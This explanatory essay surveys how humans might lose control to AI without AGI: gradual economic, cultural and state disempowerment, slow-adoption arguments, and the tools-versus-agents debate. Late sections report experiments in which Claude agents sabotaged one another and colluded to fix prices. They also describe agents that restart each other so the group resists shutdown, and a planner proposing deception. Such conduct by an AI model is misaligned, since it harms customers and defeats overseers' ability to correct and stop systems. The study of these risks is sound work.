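The present economy depends heavily on people, both as consumers and as workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% for over a century. (The first figure divides GDP by who spends it and the second by who earns it, so they overlap.) People mostly make things for other people, and most can buy things because they are paid for their work. The farmers, hauliers and baristas who supply a cup of coffee don't need to care particularly about the customer, because they are working for their own income.

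Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complex ones. Someone using a calculator, for example, still had to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may take over the more complex tasks too, which would leave displaced workers with nothing more complex to move to.

Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives for firms to adopt AI, including competitive pressure and what they call a scalability asymmetry. Norwell, a hypothetical maker of kitchen appliances with 2,000 employees, starts using an AI service to order parts. A manager approves every order, which takes two days. A rival drops this step and gets the cheapest parts within minutes, so competitive pressure leads Norwell's directors to drop it too. When Norwell expands abroad, it can copy the service for the price of the computing, while a new purchasing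 team would need years of training. This scalability asymmetry draws investors towards firms that can grow in this way.

Norwell also pays social security contributions for its staff and must follow rules on their wages and safety. Few such costs apply to AI because regulation does not yet cover it in the same way, and this governance gap makes machines cheaper still. Finally, there is anticipatory disinvestment: everybody expects AI to take over design work soon, so Norwell closes its apprenticeship scheme and students choose other subjects. A few years later the firm cannot find designers and has to automate the work, whether or not the machines are better at it.

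Norwell now has 150 employees and higher profits than ever. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, stresses that early adopters succeed, which encourages their competitors to follow. In its scenario, a board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Norwell's directors would be in the same position. Every system still obeys them, but they cannot use their authority without damaging the firm. Norwell's former staff are also buying fewer appliances, so the firm turns to making cooling equipment for data centres. Other firms' purchasing systems order this equipment, and people's wants no longer guide what Norwell makes or what its customers buy.

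Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich but lose their share of economic influence. Suppose pay for work falls from 60% of GDP to 6% while GDP grows tenfold. Total pay is unchanged, since

0.60 × 1 = 0.06 × 10,

but it now commands a tenth of its former share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. If demand from AI firms tripled the price of land and energy, the same pay would buy a third as much of either. Income from shares or from the state could make up the difference, but people would then depend on keeping their property rights or on the goodwill of the government.

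Workers could be earning more than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power, so they may have little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow during the early part of automation and collapse before it is complete.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Beliefs, habits, stories and values compete for people's attention, and the ones that people copy survive. Many spread because they are useful, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting human weaknesses. But even harmful beliefs have always needed living people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined its community usually died out too. This limit would disappear if AI systems could create, select and spread ideas by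 themselves.

People have good reasons to let AI into culture. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people cannot easily get from others, and AI tutors and therapists are available to many more people than human ones are. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI, anyone who avoids AI misses more. Societies have also had little time to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural antibodies, such as most people's learned wariness of spam. Faster cultural change would leave even less time.

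Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the reports entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the case shows a cultural pattern surviving partly because machines reproduce it easily. People also spread it because it fascinated them, so the case is far from showing a culture that no longer needs people.

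Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of the relative form of cultural disempowerment. Many Indigenous artists produce remarkable work and reach wider audiences through modern tools, yet their cultures are marginal within the states they live in. Human culture might likewise flourish but have little effect on where society goes. In the absolute form, people could no longer follow the culture around them, or would become a resource for movements they did not understand.

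*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture a larger role and says the whole process starts there, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites dates from 2014. It also seems doubtful that culture comes first, since Norwell's directors dropped their approvals because of a cheaper rival, without any change in their values.

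### The state

States have needed their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the military and do the daily work of government. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need drove states to become more responsive to citizens. A government that wants educated workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues say that authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

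AI could reduce the state's need for its citizens in three ways. If AI firms generate most of a country's income, they also pay most of its tax, and the government has less reason to care whether citizens are productive. If machines do the work of police and soldiers, the government no longer depends on people who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance could let it stop protests before they start. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens may be unable to understand it without an AI's help. States would adopt these systems to keep up with other states, to save money, and because an AI official does not take bribes or build a rival power base.

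The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so needs little from its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) develops this comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of the latter two. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on their citizens' living standards while giving them little say in government, so they illustrate relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

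*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to reverse their decisions. Each visible crisis draws money and analysts away from long-term work. The experts leave, officials rely more heavily on AI, and eventually nobody in the institution can judge what the AI recommends. In Sahoo's simulation, the point of no return comes after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, which include AGI, and are not a forecast from data. The loss of expertise, however, does not depend on AGI.

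### How loss in one system weakens the others

States regulate markets, voters replace governments, and public opinion can ruin a company, so one might object that these systems check one another. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same connections can also spread harm from one system to another. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

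Even well-meant corrections may only move the problem to another part of society. Suppose the government taxes Norwell and pays its 1,850 former employees an income. They can eat, but they now depend on the state instead of funding it. If they vote for a party that wants stricter rules on automation, Norwell can warn the finance minister that it will move its factories abroad, and the state now relies on Norwell for the tax that the workers once paid. Norwell can also pay for a persuasive AI-made campaign about cheap appliances and national competitiveness. Giving voters more direct power might make pressure on the minister less effective, but it would make the campaign more valuable to Norwell.

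None of this requires a plot by Norwell or its machines. Norwell lobbies for its profits as firms do now, but the people opposing it can no longer strike, withhold taxes or refuse to serve. People would normally use these powers to correct such a situation, so Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human control could become effectively irreversible. Critics, including the researcher Tom Davidson, dispute how far this would go.

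### Kasirzadeh's accumulative account

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already described a different kind of gradual catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. An invented scenario set in 2040 combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and rights violations. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, and markets, public order and international cooperation fail one after another because each was already fragile. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no such trigger, and it could leave the world orderly and prosperous with people no longer in charge. Kasirzadeh's version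 could happen with less capable AI, since the damage comes from many systems with local effects. But it relies on attackers, and on the failures reinforcing one another faster than people can repair them. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to test this with simulations and historical data.

### How capable the AI has to be

In the title of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, "incremental" describes how AI improves, not how good it eventually gets. They assume no sudden leap, but they do assume that machines eventually become more competitive than people in almost all of society's functions. Jedlička notes that their account and Kasirzadeh's both assume that technological progress continues without interruption.

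The strongest conclusions, such as absolute disempowerment, require machines that can do nearly everything, including physical work. Pay cannot fall towards zero while production still requires people for some essential tasks, because those people can ask for more money. A government cannot ignore its whole population while it needs some of them to repair its power stations. Many separate AI services could together do nearly all of this work without a single AGI that has its own aims, and Kulveit and colleagues say that the drift towards disempowerment can happen while each system follows its instructions.

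Much of the argument still applies to weaker AI systems. A program can pursue a bad measure too well without being better than people at anything else. Firms can stop checking automated decisions, and people can lose skills, while people still do most jobs. A ruler who wants to suppress protests needs to replace only enough of the police and army to manage without those who would refuse orders. To influence culture, AI needs to be cheap and appealing more than generally capable.

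*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how gradual disempowerment might begin with assistants that still need a human partner. Before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If the AI users win because they are faster, and if their work reflects their own values less well than unaided work would, then economically and culturally important work drifts away from human values even though people are still involved in all of it. Labour's share of income could stay near 60% throughout, so someone watching only that figure would miss the change.

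With weaker AI, the more likely result is a partial loss of influence that people could still reverse, though reversing it would get harder the longer they waited. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. It also notes that some of them might look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems managing a happy population, but that population would still have lost control of technological change.

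### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues group their proposals under four headings, the first of which is measurement. They want statisticians to record AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much these systems spend without supervision. In culture, researchers could measure how much widely consumed content still comes from people. In government, they could track the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand it. Such figures would have shown approvals disappearing at Norwell years before the jobs did.

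Other proposals would limit AI's influence through measures such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and progressive taxes on the income AI generates. Kulveit and colleagues regard these mostly as stopgaps. Each gives up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the more firms gain by evading it. A country that adopts such limits when others don't may fall behind countries whose citizens have less power. Taxing AI also raises their own concern about rentier states, because it makes the government depend on AI firms for revenue. *Position: Token Taxes* argues that legislators should therefore pass the tax early, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. An early tax might protect incomes, but it would not by itself restore citizens' influence over the government.

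The third group would strengthen people's influence directly. Democratic processes could become faster and more representative, and the law could require AI systems to produce work that people can understand. AI delegates could represent people in negotiations that move too fast for them, and better forecasting tools could show where a policy leads before anyone commits. Sahoo would go further and accept deliberate inefficiency, protecting budgets for long-term work and reserving some decisions for human deliberation, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it. But Norwell gave up its two-day approvals because they were inefficient, so such rules could last only if they also bound Norwell's rivals.

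The last heading, system-wide alignment, depends on a field of research that hardly exists yet, which the paper suggests calling "ecosystem alignment". It would draw on ecology, economics and the study of complex systems to study how to keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests. Kulveit and colleagues say there is not yet even a compelling picture of what success would look like. They believe people can still intervene, but they also state that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", a sentence that was still on their website in October 2026.

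## The case that bottlenecks and slow adoption keep change governable

Norwell's rival overtook it by dropping one approval step. Most organisations find it harder to profit from a new technology, because they have to change how they work as well as what they buy. The best-known argument that people can keep AI governable, *AI as Normal Technology* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), rests on this difficulty. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it.

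*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, contrasts its view with the expectation of superintelligence. In this view, AI can be "normal" and still have large effects. The guide suggests that readers who came to agree with it because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. The argument is about how long societies take to absorb a technology, so the quality of a new model neither supports nor refutes it. If hospitals, firms and governments changed as fast as the models do, that would be strong evidence against it.

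### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications with them, and the spread of those applications through society. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan divides the spread into early adoption and adaptation, and uses software to illustrate the resulting four stages. Researchers invent a method, the large language model. Developers turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Some people adopt it early and use it to make simple apps. Much later, society may adapt to it, for instance if software becomes so cheap that everybody has programs made for their own needs.

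Each stage has its own maximum speed. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a dependable product takes longer, because a model that gets nine answers in ten right may be useless in a job where a mistake can lead to a lawsuit. Customers then have to learn what the product is good for. Adaptation is the slowest stage because it requires changes to job descriptions, contracts, training and law. People cannot speed it up as much as the other stages, so it is the bottleneck that limits the whole process.

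Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, because a lawyer's daily work is not answering exam questions.

### How factories electrified

Their main historical example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David had compared in 1990 with the computer. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. All of it had to turn even if only one machine was in use. When owners first bought electric motors, many put a large one where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little.

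The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required different buildings, work organisation and training, and firms had to learn by trial and error what worked. In 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors supplied about 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920.

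AI has some advantages over the motor, because firms can use it through computers they already own and it can help to redesign the work around itself. A company founded around AI also has no old procedures to unlearn, just as a company building its first factory had no shafts to tear out. The forty-year lag is therefore a poor forecast for AI, but it does show that firms can buy a technology long before they reorganise around it.

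### Where mistakes are expensive

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors can ruin or end lives. They had earlier studied software that officials and companies use to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice. Most of it used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Simple models are easier to check, and regulators often demand evidence that takes years to collect.

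One of their examples is a program from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so some of its warnings came after the doctor had begun to suspect an infection.

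The case supports their point that good test results can mislead. It is weaker evidence for the speed limit, because hundreds of American hospitals were using the program before outside researchers published these results. Hospitals do exercise caution, but some of it came only after they had adopted the program.

### Control as something people build

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how much power people give an AI system, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, whereas writers who fear superintelligence often ask whether people could control something far more intelligent than themselves. Engineers already know many ways to limit that power. They can give a program only the permissions its task needs, monitor and audit it, and install fail-safes that halt it when readings go outside set limits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks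 for AI and supervising the results, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to minding machines.

They think firms will pay for this control because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Self-driving cars fit the claim. Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding. But a crash is public and easy to trace to one company. When a firm stops reviewing its automated decisions, most of the harm may fall on people outside it, which would give the firm much less reason to keep the reviews. This is the situation in Andrew Critch's production web, and regulation would have to supply the incentive that the market does not.

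### Resilience before restriction

States can govern a dangerous technology by limiting who can have it, as they do with nuclear material. For AI this could mean licences for large models or a ban on publishing them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and oppose it as a general approach. Enforcement gets harder as training gets cheaper, which Drexler also predicts. If enforcement succeeded, a few companies would hold the technology, and a failure at one of them could affect everyone.

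Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing in advance so that harm does less damage and people recover from it sooner. In phishing, for example, criminals send fraudulent emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a polite message to a customer cannot detect whether the sender is honest. An email provider can see suspicious links and thousands of identical messages, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. Other resilience measures include reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and giving defenders good AI tools. They also want governments to fund research that would reduce uncertainty about AI's future, and to favour policies that would help even if Narayanan and Kapoor's own view is wrong.

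Relying on resilience is sensible when harms stop and can be repaired. A bank, for example, can refund a customer and fix the flaw that caused the loss. Resilience helps less when the first failure is permanent, or when the society loses the skills and institutions it would need to recover.

### What adoption looked like in 2026

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI at 19.8% in early May 2026. By the start of December it was 25.0%, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports from the same survey. If the share kept rising by about five points every seven months, half of businesses would be using AI in late 2029. Large firms are ahead, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher. Between November 2025 and January 2026,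 18% of firms used it, but they accounted for 32% of employment, as *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* calculates from a special supplement to the survey. Of the firms using AI, 57% did so in three or fewer business functions. (Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the Census Bureau then widened its question from producing goods or services to any business function.)

Most individual use is also light. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a running survey of randomly sampled US employees. In August, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In May, 14% of employees whose organisations had introduced AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Kemp (2026) reports in Gallup's November article, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, that frequent users spend less time searching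 and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

In *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, Nordqvist (2026) reports an estimate from another national survey that people spent 6.3% of all work hours in May using generative AI, which saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. If people used all the saved time to do more of the same kind of work, there would be a one-time rise in output of a little over 2%.

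But the savings are very uneven. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). They found that 55% of workers did not use AI even once a month, while the 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. A national average can therefore show little change even when a few occupations change a great deal.

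Profits and wages have changed less than use has. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a company survey published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that this share had stopped growing. Eight in ten respondents nevertheless said that AI had improved their own productivity. In the previous year's survey, about twice as many companies had expected AI to shrink their workforce as later reported that it had.

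In the most careful study of wages, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about chatbots to Danish government records of pay and hours. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay among workers who took up chatbots with changes among those who did not. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, they could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. The result held even for intensive users and early-career jobs.

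Work had changed, though. Employers had created new tasks, including overseeing AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Some chatbot users had moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings. The study covers a period before agents could work alone for hours. Its method could also miss changes that affected users and non-users equally, such as a fall in pay across an occupation.

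### The reply from forecasts

People who expect slow change have a poor recent record of predicting AI's abilities. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September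 2026.

These forecasting errors concern methods, the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor already regard as fast. Todd also says most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Narayanan and Kapoor's stages predict this combination of rapid progress in the laboratory and little change in the wider economy.

Other forecasting errors are harder for them to explain, because they concern adoption. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Firms have also gone from overestimating their own adoption to underestimating it. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports a US government analysis showing that in 2023 businesses expected to adopt AI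 faster than they did. By the end of 2026, according to Lichtenberg, adoption was 2.3 percentage points ahead of what firms had predicted six months earlier. Even so, adoption is still much slower than progress in methods.

Consumer products can spread even faster. Some personal agents reached millions of people within weeks of their launch in 2026, since a new user needs only a phone and an account. Opening an account is only early adoption, and Gallup's gap between occasional and daily users suggests that many people who try a product will not change their habits much. But an agent that can send email and spend money can affect other people even if society has not reorganised around it.

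The more serious difficulty is that AI research can happen almost entirely inside one organisation. A laboratory that uses its own models to improve its next ones invents, develops and adopts the technology itself, so it does not have to wait for hospitals, insurers or schools to change their habits. Its staff are also among the most skilled users anywhere. Daily use of AI in the technology industry was already 44% in Gallup's August survey, almost three times the national figure. Scarce computing power and slow experiments may still hold such a laboratory back.

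### Which routes slow diffusion would block

Slow diffusion offers the most protection against competition and gradual disempowerment, because people keep their economic influence while employers still need them. Public resistance may slow adoption further. But Kulveit and colleagues do not assume a sudden leap, and a slow change can be as hard to undo as a fast one. Factories took forty years to electrify, and by the end no country could have gone back to steam. Delay helps only if people use it to set rules while the old arrangements still work. Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this worry. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy matter more than the catastrophes that usually get attention.

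Bottlenecks and slow adoption offer only partial protection against self-accelerating research. A laboratory could speed up its research without waiting for anyone else, so outsiders could still fail to see what was coming. But most of the results would have to pass through slower stages. A new drug needs trials and a factory however quickly an AI system designed it, which gives regulators time to decide. The exceptions are discoveries that matter as soon as one person uses them, such as a new way to break into computers.

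Slow adoption does little to limit machine-speed interaction in share trading and computer networks, where firms handed fast decisions to machines years ago. It could keep similar systems out of hospitals and power grids for longer. In biology, permits and slow laboratory work may delay the people who ask for permission. But slow adoption gives no protection after a self-spreading organism is released, because once it is reproducing in the wild, it spreads without anyone having to adopt it.

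## Whether specialised AI services stay separate or become general agents

Slow adoption gives people time to make rules, but which rules would help depends on the kind of AI they are adopting. Drexler pictured a collection of bounded services with no single agent in charge. Some early readers of his report thought firms would replace these services with general agents, which would do the work better. If those agents also had goals of their own, self-accelerating research and gradual disempowerment would be early stages of the AGI scenario rather than a separate way to lose control without AGI.

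### Why tools might give way to agents

The dispute is older than Drexler's report. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote about PASTA, suggested that people could build powerful AI as a tool rather than an agent. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data, and shows the result to its user. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore.

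Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents would replace tools because they are worth more money and because they learn better. The economic argument concerns the person who approves each action. If that person accounts for a share h of the time a decision takes, then however fast the machine becomes,

maximum speed-up of the decision = 1/h.

If a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person's approval, improving the program can at most double its overall speed. The pressure to remove the person grows as the program improves. Suppose a program drafts a design in ten hours and an engineer takes one hour to approve it. Dropping the approval cuts the total from eleven hours to ten, which may not be worth the risk. If a better program drafts the design in six minutes, dropping the approval cuts the total from 66 minutes to six.

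People who work with AI may also stop adding anything to the result. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a misplaced click.

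The argument about learning is that an agent can learn better by choosing which examples to study, how long to think and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, began by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to give advice.

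Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, but the proof doesn't account for this. The word "agent" is also used broadly here, since it includes a program that picks which photographs to learn from next but isn't planning to affect anything outside its training. Drexler's services could use this technique and still stop when their task was done. So Gwern gives good reasons to expect systems that take actions, but much weaker reasons to expect them to have lasting goals of their own.

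### Ngo's dilemma

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a superhuman AGI. He doubted that these services would be both safe and competitive, because powerful services would be hard to make safe individually and weak ones would be hard to combine into a system that could compete with a unified agent.

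Weak services are hard to combine partly because many tasks do not split neatly. Ngo's example was the post he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout, and he revised that impression as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold such an impression and pass it to a separate essay-writing service. An AGI might well have modules, as the brain has lobes, but Ngo thought that requiring modules to have jobs people can specify, or even understand, would make a system uncompetitive.

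People also use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If a legal service and a medical service both need to read, remember and plan, it is cheaper to build those abilities once. If the shared system can learn a new job as quickly as a person can, nobody needs to develop a separate service for it.

Ngo expected developers to train an overseer to direct the other services. It would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans for as long as they took, so it would be hard to call it a bounded service. If the overseer had a goal, it could use every other service to pursue that goal. Ngo also predicted that a company would have no reason to keep a human chief executive who could no longer improve on an AI's strategy. The owners might then tell the AI to maximise shareholder value without limit. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more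 relevant than other threats.

### Drexler's replies and Shah's middle position

Drexler answered that a unified agent seems simpler only because people treat it as a black box. The mechanism that lets an agent combine chemistry with planning should also let developers combine a chemistry service with a planning service. The services could exchange long lists of numbers instead of words, and developers could jointly train services that often work together. He also thought that most skills have few direct links. For example, a system for organic synthesis has little use for ancient Greek. Developers could divide the overseer into bounded services too, he argued. Ngo had expected this reply, and thought the real disagreement was over whether the divided version could compete.

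Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a detailed summary of Drexler's report, pointed out that these replies weaken part of the case for separate services, which is that people can inspect what passes between them. Much of this advantage disappears if developers train the services together and the services communicate in numbers nobody can read.

Shah split the dispute into two questions: whether AI systems will be modular and easy to inspect or integrated and opaque, and whether integrated systems will pursue long-term goals. For any given task, he expected collections of services to come first and a single integrated system to replace them once developers had enough data and computing power. By then, people would be using collections of services for harder tasks. He thought it reasonable to expect even the integrated systems to specialise in bounded tasks, but still worried that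 training might give them hidden aims.

Shah illustrated how bounded services could handle a long project by imagining one that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another that carries out the next step. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, objected that a planner told to cure cancer might still propose deceiving anyone who would get in the way. Shah conceded the point, but said the dangerous aim would then be in the plan rather than in the service. People can read a plan before anyone acts on it. They may not keep doing so, because reading plans takes time, and Gwern's calculation applies to that time as well.

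Shah and Ngo also disagreed about the role of chief executive. Shah thought a company could keep a human in the job without losing much, because an AI adviser would do most of the thinking and the human would only check it. Ngo said this made the AI the chief executive and the human a board of directors. Shah replied that people have considerable control over today's chief executives. That is true, but a board's control is only useful if it can bear the consequences of overruling the executive, and Norwell's board could not.

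### General capability from many limited agents

Services might also stay separate but become generally capable together, without anyone planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this possibility "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They apply the term AGI to a whole network of agents, none of which would qualify alone.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of AI agents producing a financial report. One agent receives the request and has a second find company filings and market news. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The coordinating agent then combines the results. A network like this could do what an AGI does if it covered a large enough range of tasks. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to favour such networks, because the best model is too expensive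 for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

In Drexler's account, developers assemble services deliberately and can build in safeguards. A patchwork could instead form among agents with different owners who never agreed to build anything together. It might grow gradually, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks. People might still do narrow jobs in it for agents that set the objectives. Because there is no single system to test, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

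Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), sort the ways such groups fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with groups of Claude agents that produced all three:

- Miscoordination: agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs, and the system accepted 117.
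- Conflict: three copies of a model received orders to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without being told about one another. They assumed hostility and sabotaged each other's work. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the test, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.
- Collusion: between three and eight agents sold the same product, each with the aim of maximising its own profit. Given a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

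Collusion is the purest case of a route without AGI. Each seller's agent did what its owner wanted, and the customers paid more.

### What developers had built by late 2026

Drexler was most clearly wrong to expect specialised parts, as he largely accepted in 2023. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and helped engineers with large software projects. Shared faculties proved as valuable as Ngo thought. Anthropic also reported that an earlier version, Fable 5, had a larger lead over the company's other models on longer and more complex tasks. Companies now sell general models as personal agents to millions of people, though Drexler had seen little demand for general agents.

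He was more accurate about how people would use these models. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026) describes how Asana, which makes work-management software, gives Claude agents limited roles and keeps their work visible to everyone. Narrow systems also remain in use, often alongside general ones. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* explains that separate AI systems screen requests to the model for signs of misuse. In science, general models use specialist software, as Stanford's Biomni does with biomedical tools.

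A mathematical project shows how quickly the human role can shrink. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under a researcher's direction. The agents used a platform designed for such work, because earlier attempts had failed when agents lost track of the project. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 copies of a newer model then repeated the job with general-purpose tools and no researcher steering. One copy led the other 999, and they finished in 28.7 hours. The larger team had a head start, with 47 results from the earlier proof and a list of 60 statements to establish. Still, within two months a researcher was no longer directing the work, as Gwern would have predicted, and the lead agent was a modest version of Ngo's overseer.

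The job was also bounded, as Drexler favours. The agents had a fixed goal and no internet access, and a separate program checked every command before it ran. Proofs suit this arrangement unusually well because they divide into statements that a computer can verify.

Groups did much worse on work that is hard to divide. When Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, the teams produced a bad game whichever model they used, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. In another test, groups of four had to make a choice when each member held different facts. With most models, groups chose correctly only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. This supports Ngo's view that dividing a problem among services worsens performance,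 though the loss seems to be shrinking.

Shah's forecast has held up best. Integrated models took over tasks that once needed special arrangements, people moved on to harder projects with teams of agents, and most of the work still consists of bounded jobs. However, agents stay in bounded roles mostly because their operators choose to keep them there. Losing control without AGI remains a distinct route, but the technology does less to keep it distinct than Drexler had hoped.

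### Whether aligning each system is enough

Tomašev and colleagues hold that every agent in a network must be aligned individually, but that this will not make the network safe. The price-fixing experiment shows one reason. Another is that a group of agents can keep running even if each agent stops when told to. Suppose ten agents each have the ordinary instruction to restart any other agent that goes offline. If someone stops them one at a time, the others will restart each one, and the group will never stop. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites a formal result of this kind, that agents which each accept correction can be impossible to correct as a group.

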